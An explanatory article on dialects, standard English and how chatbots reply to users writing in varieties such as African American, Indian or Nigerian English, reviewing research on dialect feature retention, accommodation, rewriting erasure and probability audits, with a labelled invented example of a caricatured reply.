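# Default to standard American English: how chatbots respond to users who write in dialect

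## Dialects, standard English and what a chatbot's reply can match

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Someone in Lagos, Glasgow or Atlanta may type a question in the English they use with family and friends, but the reply usually comes back in standard English, most often American. Whether this harms the user depends on several things that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them takes a little linguistics and a rough idea of how companies build chatbots.

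### What a dialect is

A dialect is a form of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Many linguists prefer the word "variety", which means the same thing but is less disparaging. Everybody speaks at least one. A user may never mention race or nationality to a chatbot, but as Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke observe in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the conversation will inevitably be in some dialect.

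The line between a dialect and a language is mostly political. Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages even though their speakers generally understand each other, while different kinds of Chinese are popularly considered dialects of one language even though their speakers often cannot. Both examples come from the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which responded to critics of the school board of Oakland, California. In December 1996 the board had recognized the variety that many of its African American students spoke and decided to take it into account when teaching them standard English. Linguists now usually call that variety African American English (AAE); older names include Ebonics and African American Vernacular English. The resolution states that it is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties",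 and that labels such as "lazy" or "broken English" are incorrect.

"Rule-governed" means that speakers follow patterns that a linguist can describe and that make some sentences wrong. In AAE, the unchanging "be" in "They be waking up too early" marks a recurring event, and "They been left" means that they left a long time ago. Standard English has no verb form reserved for either meaning and usually needs an extra word or phrase, such as "always" or "a long time ago". An outsider therefore cannot produce AAE by adding "be" to sentences at random.

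### The standard as one dialect among others

The British linguist Peter Trudgill argues in *Standard English* that standard English is one dialect among many, though it is easy to see it as English itself and the other dialects as departures from it. He considers it unusual because dictionaries and grammar books have fixed its forms and because it marks social position, not region. He estimates that only about 12 to 15 percent of people in Britain speak it natively, most of them near the top of the social scale. It became the standard because the people who used it had the most power, wealth and prestige.

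The grammar of standard English is not especially logical either. It adds an ending to the verb only for "he", "she" and "it" ("I go", "he goes"), and it forms "myself" from the possessive "my" but "himself" from the object pronoun "him". Many other dialects are more regular on both points. Some also make distinctions that standard English lacks, such as "you" for one person and "youse" for several.

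Trudgill also separates dialect from formality. He counts "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" as standard English, despite the slang and swearing. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" sounds rather formal, but its "were" places it in a dialect of northern England. Likewise, a chatbot's breezy reply full of exclamation marks can be entirely standard English.

Linguists disagree about whether anyone speaks standard English. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) follows the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green in treating it as an idealized norm that no real community speaks. Trudgill rejects that view outright. Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions. Trudgill defines the standard by its grammar and allows any accent and any amount of slang, so he can count its speakers, while Lippi-Green criticizes a perfectly uniform spoken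 ideal, which nobody meets. The standard is not a neutral baseline on either account. A dictionary definition reproduced in *Standard Language Myth* (2019) introduces a social criterion by describing standard English as the usage "of the educated", and the chapter objects that this wording allows for regional differences but not social ones.

Standard American English (SAE) is the version that schools, offices and publishers in the United States expect. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) trace its norms to middle-class white men, who have held a disproportionate share of power in the country. They use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that such a variety is better than the rest. A minoritized variety is one whose speakers carry a stigma or hold less power, even if they are numerous. Fleisig and colleagues apply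 the term to African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English, and India alone has several times the population of the United States.

Speakers of these varieties already face discrimination from other people. The linguist John Baugh telephoned landlords about advertised apartments, opening with the same sentence each time but in one of three accents. Stanford Magazine's *using linguistics to fight housing discrimination* reports that when he used an African American or Latino accent, landlords routinely failed to call back or told him the apartment was gone. When he used what he calls professional standard English, they generally invited him to see it. This was an informal pilot, and a voice carries cues that typed text does not.

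People can also be penalized for writing in dialect. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which graders of standardized tests penalized errors more harshly when students wrote with AAE grammar. The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers, holds that negative attitudes toward AAE are an obstacle to learning, but that AAE itself is not.

The stakes can be higher still in court. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) examines the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a close friend of Trayvon Martin, the Florida teenager George Zimmerman shot dead in 2012. Jeantel had been on the phone with Martin until the last minutes of the encounter. She testified for nearly six hours at Zimmerman's trial, but the jury disregarded her evidence in its deliberations. King and Rickford place the case within a wider history of stigma against speech like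 hers. In Louisiana, Warren Demesme asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". A 2017 state supreme court opinion, which Harvey and colleagues also cite, treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and therefore not a clear request for a lawyer.

### Spelling, vocabulary and grammar

Typed text mostly doesn't show pronunciation, although some writers spell words as they say them, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" in AAE posts on Twitter. Dialect still shows in spelling, vocabulary and grammar.

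| Level | Variety | Example | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | British and many others | colour, analyse | color, analyze |
| Vocabulary | British | flat | apartment |
| Vocabulary | Scottish | Hogmanay | New Year's Eve |
| Grammar | African American | This jacket machine washable? | Is this jacket machine washable? |
| Grammar | African American | Ain't nobody home. | Nobody is home. |
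| Grammar | Kenyan | All I wish you is happy stay. | All I wish you is a happy stay. |
| Grammar | Indian | What you would like to read? | What would you like to read? |

The jacket question has no "is". Linguists call this a zero copula; a copula is the verb "to be" when it links a subject to a description. "Ain't nobody" is an example of negative concord, in which two negative words express a single negation. Trudgill notes that most nonstandard dialects of English around the world permit it. The Kenyan sentence leaves out the article "a".

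Spelling, vocabulary and grammar are not equally important in matching a user's dialect. Spelling is a convention that people learn at school, and Trudgill holds that it has nothing to do with standard English as a dialect. A reply that keeps a Nigerian user's "colour" therefore matches very little of that user's English. Vocabulary is more telling, but a program can copy a word straight from the question. Grammar is the hardest to match by copying, because the reply has to use the dialect's patterns in new sentences.

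Hardly any feature belongs to one variety alone. Fleisig and colleagues list article omission for Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan and Jamaican English, and a missing "to be" for African American and Jamaican English, with examples from Singapore as well. People also don't use every feature of their dialect each time they could. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a database by 84 linguists, rates how common 235 features are across 51 varieties, from obligatory to rare. A short message from a lifelong speaker of African American English may contain none of its features, in which case a chatbot's reply has no dialect features to match.

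### How people adjust to each other

People usually adjust how they speak in conversation, at least a little. Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s, describes these adjustments. As Giles and Ogay explain in *Communication Accommodation Theory* (2007), speakers converge on each other's speech when they want approval or easier understanding, and diverge from it when they want to stress a group identity. They may also keep speaking as before, which the theory calls maintenance. Listeners generally like convergence, but they may find it suspicious or condescending when a person of higher status adopts the speech of someone of lower status. A speaker who relies on a stereotype of the other person's group can also converge too far and give offense. Speakers of other varieties are widely expected to move toward the prestigious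 one, so they tend to do the adjusting.

The meaning of a match depends on the setting. Giles and Ogay describe a case from Spain, where Catalans by custom spoke Catalan only with each other. A Castilian speaker who tried some Catalan often got an answer in Castilian, and felt shut out even though the reply was in their own language. A chatbot that answers dialect in dialect could likewise seem courteous or presumptuous, and its wording alone would not be enough to tell which.

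Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, apply the theory to artificial intelligence and expect programs, like people, to adjust too much or too little for their users. The theory's vocabulary transfers well, but its explanations are less reliable here because they rest on human motives such as wanting to be liked. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measure convergence only as resemblance between consecutive turns of a conversation, and suspect that its causes in programs are very different from those in people.

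### Where a chatbot's English comes from

Companies build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At this point, the model tends to continue a text in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and on judgments, made by people or other programs, about which of two answers is better. Often they first use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Finally, the company that offers the product writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These might include instructions to be brief, to discuss only a shop's own goods, or to use a particular variety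 of English.

A preference for standard English could enter at any of these points. Post-training seems to affect convergence in general. Blevins and colleagues found that models usually echoed the other speaker less after post-training, though they looked at features such as length and common function words, not dialect.

### One message, four replies

Suppose a shopper on a clothing site types "this jacket machine washable?" The jacket's label says to wash it cold and hang it to dry. The replies below are invented.

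| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard and correct | Yes, this jacket is machine washable. Wash it cold and hang it up to dry. |
| Matched and correct | Yeah, this jacket machine washable. Wash it cold and hang it up, don't put it in no dryer. |
| Matched but caricatured | Yooo fam, dis jacket be washable fo sho! Cold water, den hang it up, ya feel me? |
| Misunderstood | Here are some machine-washable jackets you might like. |

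Dialect matching means replying in the user's variety without being told to. Anyone who knows the variety can check for it by comparing the message with the reply. A prompt that asks the model to copy the user's style tests imitation instead, and a model may be able to imitate a dialect that it never uses unprompted. The caricature adds a lot of slang that the shopper never used, and it uses "be", which should mark something that recurs, to describe a fixed property of one jacket. A crude count of features might still score it above the natural reply, because much of it looks like AAE.

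Comprehension is a separate matter, which depends on whether the reply responds to what the shopper meant. The standard reply and the caricature both do. The list of other jackets does not, and Harvey and colleagues got that kind of answer when they asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, this same question. Standard wording is therefore not a sign that a program failed to understand, since a program could also list the wrong jackets in flawless AAE.

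Answer quality is a separate matter. "No, dry-clean only" would show that the program had understood the question but got the facts wrong. A bare "Yes" would be true but wouldn't warn the shopper that a dryer would ruin the jacket. Researchers use the term quality-of-service harm when a system works less well for some groups of users than for others. The caricature gives sound washing advice, but its portrayal of the speaker is insulting. This is a representational harm, the term for stereotyping, demeaning or leaving out a group.

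None of this shows which reply the shopper would prefer, so a researcher has to ask. Speakers of the same variety may disagree, and one person may want different things on different days. The Linguistic Society of America, while defending AAE, also said that Americans benefit from learning standard English. A user who asks in AAE for help with a letter to a landlord may well want the letter in standard English, but may or may not want the rest of the chat in standard English.

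## Comparing users' messages with the replies they get

The most direct way to test whether a chatbot matches a user's dialect is to list the dialect's features and count them in both the messages and the replies. Fleisig and colleagues did this for ten varieties of English in 2024, and later papers still cite the result. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so the figures describe an early ChatGPT. Other researchers have since tested newer models, compared models with people, and studied what happens when a model rewrites a user's text.

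### Ten varieties, about fifty messages each

The researchers collected roughly 50 informal messages in each variety, written by native speakers on everyday subjects such as family news or travel tips. The Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian messages were personal letters from the International Corpus of English, which linguists built to compare national varieties. The Scottish messages were letters and other correspondence. The AAE messages were tweets, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the American and British ones were posts from Reddit forums about particular cities.

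GPT-3.5 Turbo received each message with an instruction to reply as its recipient. The instruction did not mention dialect or style, so the test was whether the model would match the writer's language without being asked to. The setting is a little unusual because people normally write to a chatbot as a program, while here the model stood in for a friend or cousin, who would often have spoken the same variety as the writer.

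For each variety, the team chose ten features that linguists describe as distinctive. The Indian list included words borrowed from Indian languages, English words with a special Indian sense, a missing "a" or "the", and "isn't it" as an all-purpose tag ("You are going tomorrow, isn't it?"). Two team members independently marked which features appeared in each message and reply, ignoring repeats within a text. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team averaged their counts, which is why the table includes a half.

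| Variety | Retention | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

Feature retention is the number of dialect features in the replies divided by the number in the messages. The Indian English messages contained 73 features and the replies to them contained 12, so retention was 16 percent.

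Most of those 12 were single words. Words borrowed from Indian languages appeared in 17 messages and 7 replies, and English words used in an Indian sense appeared in 15 messages and 2 replies. A missing article was the most common feature in the messages, with an average count of 20.5. The average for the replies was 0.5, because one reviewer noticed a single case and the other noticed none. Writers left out "to be" in about 15 of the AAE messages, but none of the replies left it out.

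The dialect words in the replies were often copied straight from the messages. A message that mentioned Hogmanay got a reply that mentioned Hogmanay, and a Kenyan writer's "nyawa-choma", a dish of grilled meat, came back as "nyama choma". The reviewers also looked for features that appeared in a reply but not in the message. They found that GPT-3.5 added some for American and British English but none for the other eight varieties, whereas a Jamaican friend writing back would presumably use some Jamaican forms that the original letter lacked.

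### British spelling fades, but American spelling does not always replace it

The team also classified the spelling in every text as American ("favor"), British ("favour"), or neither, if the text contained no word that the two spell differently. The table leaves out American English and AAE, for which American spelling is the local norm.

| Variety | British spelling, messages | British spelling, replies | American spelling, replies | Neither, replies |
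|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard British | 45% | 5% | 33% | 62% |
| Indian | 59% | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| Irish | 58% | 2% | 27% | 70% |
| Scottish | 67% | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Kenyan | 34% | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Nigerian | 22% | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| Singaporean | 28% | 6% | 14% | 80% |
| Jamaican | 13% | 0% | 23% | 77% |

British spelling mostly disappeared in the replies. For Indian English, it fell from 59 percent in users' messages to 9 percent in the replies. But more than half of the replies to Indian writers, and 70 percent of those to Irish and Scottish writers, had no word like "colour" that would show whether the spelling was British or American. Fleisig and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they wrote, in a blog post about the study, that replies to messages with British spelling "almost universally revert to American spelling".

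The comparison is fairer if it includes only replies with identifiably American or British spelling. For Indian English, 36 percent of replies used American spelling and 9 percent used British, a ratio of four to one. For Nigerian English, the ratio was 45 to one. When a word could be spelled either way, GPT-3.5 clearly favored the American spelling, even in replies to British writers. In many short exchanges, though, an Indian or Irish user would have seen no spelling to object to.

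### How much the retention figures can support

The figures of 78 percent for American English and 16 percent for Indian English are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The American list consists mostly of grammar found in almost any passage of standard English, such as a form of "to be", an -s on verbs after "she" or "it", and adverbs in -ly. Forms of "to be" occurred in 48 of the American messages and 46 of the replies. They would surely have occurred in nearly all the replies to Kenyans too, but nobody counted them there. A model that wrote the same standard English to everyone would still score very high on the American list.

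The British figure has the same problem, because every grammatical item on the British list is also normal in American English. Only the tenth item, distinctive British words such as "flat" and "holiday", separates the two. These appeared in 32.5 messages and 16.5 replies, so about half survived. The comparable figures for other varieties are 41 percent for words borrowed from Indian languages, 26 percent for Kenyan borrowings, 13 percent for distinctive AAE words and 5 percent for Scottish borrowings. British English keeps its lead when like is compared with like, but the lead over Indian English is far smaller than the headline numbers suggest. (Adding English words with an Indian sense lowers the Indian figure to 28 percent.)

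The counts are also small. Irish English scored 4 percent and Jamaican English 2 percent, but the replies to each contained only one feature. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the Indian figure runs from about 10 to 27 percent, which includes the Nigerian and Kenyan figures. The data support ranking American and British English far above the other eight varieties, but not much of a ranking among those eight.

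Fleisig and colleagues found that, among the eight minoritized varieties, retention rose with the estimated number of speakers, and they proposed that varieties with more speakers supply more training text. That may be right, but the correlation rests on eight points, and most of it comes from the gap between Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English and the other five varieties, which all have retention close to zero. The speaker numbers are national populations (for AAE, the Black population of the United States), which the researchers offer only as rough upper limits. Population is also a loose guide to how much text people put online. For example, there are almost as many Black Americans as Kenyans, but retention was three times as high for Kenyan English as for AAE.

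Finally, no people answered the same messages, so it is hard to know how low 16 percent is. A Scottish aunt might easily reply without a single Scots word. The human figure could be fairly low for vocabulary tied to a subject, but that is much less plausible for grammar. Someone who habitually leaves out articles will leave some out of the reply too, so a figure near zero is very probably lower than a fellow speaker's would be.

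### Models that echo their users more than people do

Two other studies include people, and at first their results seem to show the opposite. Blevins and colleagues took existing dialogues from everyday conversations written by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. They had 16 versions of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. This let them compare each model's turn with the original turn by the human speaker or scriptwriter.

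They measured the length of a turn, its mix of function words (small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions), the overlap in proper nouns, and the share of words that were new. For length and function words, the score is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the values for two consecutive turns. A 10-word reply to a 30-word turn scores 1 − 20/40, or 0.5, and a 30-word reply would score 1.

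In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue source, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human had, and in 30 they matched that turn's length more closely. Much of this excess came from models that had only been pretrained. Post-trained models were often closer to the human level and sometimes below it, although they repeated names from the previous turn more than people did.

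A high score on function words can also be misleading. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", than the human speakers did, whether or not the previous turn had contained one. Most human turns contain no quantifier either, so the model often matched its partner because neither had used one.

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real dialogues rather than staged ones, using WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, with replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Blevins measured the two sides separately, taking the probability that a reply contains a given feature when the preceding message contains it and subtracting the overall probability that a reply contains it. For negating words such as "not", ChatGPT scored 0.213 in English, meaning its replies were 21 percentage points more likely to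 contain a negation after a message with one than they were overall.

Averaged over nine classes of function words, ChatGPT's convergence score was 0.068 and its users' was 0.035. In two comparison collections of people talking to other people, scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.036. The difference was larger for common nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.442, its users scored 0.141, and people talking to other people scored 0.103 to 0.132. In the other seven languages tested, ChatGPT also converged more than its users did.

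Some of the difference in nouns probably reflects the task, since somebody who asks how to open a file will get an answer about a file. Blevins partly controlled for this with a collection of technical support chats, in which the people giving help echoed nouns no more than the people asking for it. But those chats had about 240 tokens per conversation, compared with more than 2,500 in WildChat, so ChatGPT's answers had much more room to repeat a noun.

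None of this conflicts with low dialect retention, because neither study counted dialect features. Nouns such as "file" and function words such as "not" belong to every variety of English. Suppose a user mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", and the reply begins "If your sister keeps dragging you to the movies". The reply would score well on nouns because it repeats "sister" and "movies", but it would score zero on this dialect feature because it changes the AAE verb form "keep" to standard "keeps". Function words could reveal dialect, since Kenyan and Indian writers sometimes leave out articles. But the WildChat measure depends only on whether a message contains any article, and most messages of a few sentences do, even when several are missing.

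The two sets of findings are consistent. The dialect features that GPT-3.5 kept were largely words it could copy from the message, which is the kind of echoing that Blevins measured. It very rarely kept the grammar around those words.

### Newer chatbots and a stricter count

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent feature counts and address several weaknesses of the 2024 study. They wrote 287 requests for things such as advice, explanations and creative writing, each in standard American English and six other varieties. All versions of a request have the same content, so a difference between the replies should come from the dialect. The researchers also ignored quotations and any run of four or more words that a reply shared with the request, so repeating "keep dragging me to" from a request would not add to a reply's feature count.

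Their main measure starts from dialect density. This is the number of times a feature occurs, divided by the number of places where it could have occurred. They then calculate a convergence ratio:

convergence ratio = (density in replies to the dialect version − density in replies to the standard version) ÷ (density in the dialect requests − density in the standard requests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a variety's features appear in 30 percent of the possible places in the dialect requests and in none in the standard requests. If they appear in 3 percent of the possible places in replies to the dialect version and in none in replies to the standard version, the ratio is 3/30, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's dialect made no difference. For spelling and for Nigerian Pidgin, where replies contain too few clear opportunities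 for the features to appear, the researchers counted features per 100 words instead.

Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5. For AAE the ratio never exceeded 0.009, so replies to AAE users and to standard English users were almost identical in dialect. The ratio was higher for British spelling, at 0.089 to 0.207, but still well short of a match. They also tested requests in informal standard English, for which the ratio was at most 0.053. The newer chatbots therefore seem to default to standard wording for everyone who writes casually, not only for speakers of a stigmatized dialect.

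Nigerian Pidgin was the exception, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, the highest being about half of a full match. These ratios don't show progress on the 13 percent that Fleisig and colleagues found for Nigerian letters, because Nigerian Pidgin is different from Nigerian English. Linguists generally treat Pidgin as a separate language, with much of its vocabulary from English and a very different grammar. One possible explanation is that chatbots respond to Pidgin somewhat as they would to French, by answering in the language of the question, while they treat AAE as English to be answered in standard form. Kou and colleagues did not test this.

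A lack of ability explains only part of the AAE result. When the researchers asked OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to reply in AAE, its replies contained AAE features at 57 percent of the rate found in genuine AAE text, compared with under 1 percent without the request. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini tended to underuse the AAE grammar it examined, though it did not study replies to users.

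Fleisig and colleagues used messages written by native speakers. Kou and colleagues, whose design was stricter, made their dialect versions with automatic rules, and nobody rated how natural they sounded. Real users may use more or fewer dialect features, or combine them differently. The team repeated the AAE test on real tweets with one of the open models, and convergence was again close to zero after post-training. They did not run this check on the five commercial chatbots.

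### How much dialect a good reply would contain

A reply with a perfect score on either measure would probably not be a good one. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked linguists and other native speakers to review the grammatical features listed for their own dialect in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, rating how common each one was and whether a chatbot should use it. The two ratings differed widely. Everyone agreed that people often use "like" as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") and that a chatbot should not. Depending on the dialect, reviewers ruled out up to 90 percent of the features.

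The researchers then generated two versions of the same replies, one with the grammar users would use and one with only the grammar the reviewers had approved for a chatbot. Native speakers of six dialects chose the version with only approved grammar in about 81 percent of comparisons and the other in about 4 percent, with no preference in the rest. Indian English speakers had no preference more often, choosing the approved version in 53 percent of comparisons and the other in 6 percent. The six dialects did not include AAE or Jamaican English, and the speakers were not offered a reply in standard American English.

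This partly fills in the missing baseline, although it records what people think a chatbot should write, not what a person would write. It suggests that a retention rate of, say, 20 percent for grammar could be about right. The replies from GPT-3.5 still fall short, because even the restrained versions used local vocabulary and spelling, and an American spelling in a reply to an Indian user doesn't meet that more modest standard.

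Oh and colleagues also gave 17 models conversations with candidate replies in different dialects, and tested whether they could pick the one that suited the user. The best models chose correctly about 70 percent of the time. When asked to name the dialect of a conversation, models often mistook Canadian English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Claude Opus 4.1 labeled Canadian conversations correctly 33 percent of the time and called them American 31 percent of the time. Some mismatched replies may therefore occur because the model misidentifies the user's dialect. This explanation is weaker for AAE, since the models that Kou and colleagues tested could write it when told to.

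### When a model rewrites the user's own text

People also ask chatbots to polish an email or correct a paragraph. Losing dialect matters differently in these cases because the result goes out under the user's name. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "cultural ghosting" for when a model keeps a text's meaning but removes the wording that ties it to a place. Its opening example is an Indian office email asking a colleague to "do the needful" and "revert back", which is rewritten to ask the colleague to complete the task and respond.

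They collected 1,490 texts from emails, social media and news articles and labeled 601 as Indian English, 261 as Singaporean, 89 as Nigerian and 539 as American. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, rewrote every text under three different instructions, producing 22,350 rewrites. The first instruction asked for a more professional and grammatical text, the second for better clarity and grammar, and the third for the same as the second while preserving "cultural voice & regional expressions".

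To measure the loss, the researchers compiled 108 markers, such as "prepone" (to move a meeting earlier), "kindly" and "discuss about". A text's erasure rate is the share of its markers that the rewrite removes. If a text has three markers and the rewrite keeps one, the rate is two thirds.

Navneet and colleagues report an average erasure rate of 10.26 percent. Their count of individual markers gives a much higher rate under the instruction to be more professional, where the models removed 1,657 of 3,120 markers, or 53 percent. They state that they left texts without markers out of the average, but it appears to include them. The collection contains only 624 markers, fewer than one for every two texts, yet the sample sizes in the statistical tests correspond to all 1,490 texts. Counting every text without a marker as a text with no erasure would pull the average far down. The 53 percent figure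 is more useful to someone who wants to know what happens to "do the needful" in a request for a more professional email.

When models rewrote users' text, markers of politeness and social position, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", disappeared 71.5 percent of the time, grammatical markers 56 percent and vocabulary 37 percent. In replies, grammatical markers almost never survived. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, because a model that rewrites can leave the user's sentences alone, while a model that replies has to produce new ones.

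Asking for cultural voice lowered the average erasure rate from 11.6 percent under the "professional" instruction to 8.2 percent, a relative drop of 29 percent. Texts without markers may make both averages too low, but they would lower both by the same proportion, so the relative drop should still hold. In a small trial with 200 texts, forcing the model to copy the marked expressions cut erasure by 47 percent.

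The study has other limitations. An instruction to make a text "grammatically correct" encourages a model to change "discuss about" to "discuss". A human editor might have done the same, but the study has no human edits for comparison. The source collections include the emails of Enron, an American energy company, so it is unclear how many texts came from speakers of the three varieties. No native speakers judged the rewrites. Qwen3-8B had the lowest erasure rate, 3.5 percent, but its output was also the least similar in meaning to the originals. A model that commented on a text or quoted it, instead of rewriting it, would also combine low erasure with low similarity.

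An experiment with human writers avoids some of these problems. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces in English on cultural subjects such as food and rituals. A random half of each group received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others wrote unaided. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Random assignment makes this shift better evidence of cause and effect than a count of markers before and after a rewrite. But the shift covers more than dialect, because writers could also accept suggestions about what to say about a festival or a favorite dish.

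## Which continuation a model finds more likely

Free replies are hard to compare because they differ in content as well as dialect. To avoid this problem, researchers give a model the opening of a sentence in African American English (AAE) and two prewritten endings with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard American English. They then check which ending the model gives a higher probability. They call this a preference, but it is only a difference between two probabilities.

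### From GPT-2 to a corpus of 17,479 tweets

This line of work began with Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They collected 2,019 AAE tweets and paid crowd workers to rewrite them in standard English. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, then continued the first part of each version. Other crowd workers rated the standard version's continuation better in 54.5 percent of comparisons and the AAE version's better in 32.8 percent. The researchers did not select these raters for knowing AAE, so some may have given lower ratings because of the dialect itself.

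*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) measured how well three models could predict a phrase hidden in the middle of a text. The 346 AAE texts came from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and AAE speakers wrote the standard English versions. The models were generally worse at predicting the hidden phrases in AAE than in standard English. The gap was widest for verb phrases, where AAE has forms that standard English lacks, such as the future "gone" in "I'm gone do it later".

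The largest study of this kind is *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which introduced a corpus called REAL-AAE. It contains 17,479 sets of three texts: a real tweet, a standard English translation, and a translation of the standard English back into AAE. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both translations. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,000 of the sets. In 83 percent of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the translation kept the tweet's meaning. This figure measures agreement among the raters, not the share of translations they considered faithful.

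### How to score two endings

One of the tweets begins "But I ain't doing no dishes" and continues "Imma stay in my room". The standard ending is "I'm going to stay in my room". The probabilities below and the wording of the standard opening are invented.

| Opening | "Imma stay in my room" | "I'm going to stay in my room" |
|---|---|---|
| But I ain't doing no dishes, | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| But I'm not doing any dishes, | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

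All four numbers are tiny because there are so many ways to finish a sentence. The log-probability score for an opening is

b = log P(matched ending) − log P(mismatched ending)

where "matched" means in the same dialect as the opening. After the AAE opening, b is log(0.00002) − log(0.00008), or about −1.4 with natural logarithms. The negative sign means that the model favors the standard ending, in this case by four to one. After the standard opening, b is about 4.6, a preference of 100 to one for the standard ending.

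This invented model always gives the standard English ending a higher probability, but the dialect of the opening still affects its predictions. The AAE ending is 20 times as probable after the AAE opening as after the standard one.

To get one figure per model, the researchers subtract the AAE score from the standard score and average the result over all the tweets. Here that gives 4.6 − (−1.4), or 6.0. This equals the sum of the standard ending's advantages after the two openings, so a high figure does not show that a model ignores the user's dialect. For example, a model with scores of 4.6 and +1 would favor the matching ending both times and still have a figure of 3.6 in favor of standard English.

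Perplexity is a related measure that allows for length. If a text has n tokens and the model gives it a probability of P, then

perplexity = P^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens at each step. If the AAE ending has six tokens and the standard one has eight, their perplexities after the AAE opening are 6.1 and 3.3, respectively. The standard ending's lower perplexity means that the model predicts it more easily.

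The third measure is a multiple-choice question. The model gets the opening and both endings, labeled A and B in random order, and must pick the one that "best follows the context".

### What six models preferred

The researchers tested six post-trained open models from 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After an AAE opening, all six gave the standard endings lower perplexity. Five of the six favored the standard ending to the tweet about the dishes.

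The multiple-choice results were less uniform. The table shows how often each model picked the AAE ending in the main audit and in 2,000 test pairs from the same paper's later trial of a way to weaken the preference.

| Model | Main audit, AAE opening | Main audit, standard opening | Test pairs, AAE opening | Test pairs, standard opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.4% | 33.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
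| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 50.6% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.3% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 43.4% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 40.1% | 20.9% | 39.3% | 10.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 30.4% | 20.1% | 32.6% | 20.3% |

In the main audit, after an AAE opening, Phi-4 picked the standard ending 59.9 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the AAE ending 63.4 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 picked each ending close to 50 percent of the time, whatever the opening.

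The multiple-choice figures suggest that most models adapt to an opening in African American English (AAE), but start with such a strong preference for standard English that they usually still choose it. Phi-4 picked the AAE ending about twice as often after an AAE opening as after a standard one, and four of the other five models also moved toward AAE in the main audit. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reaches a stronger conclusion from the perplexities, that models fail to adapt to an AAE opening.

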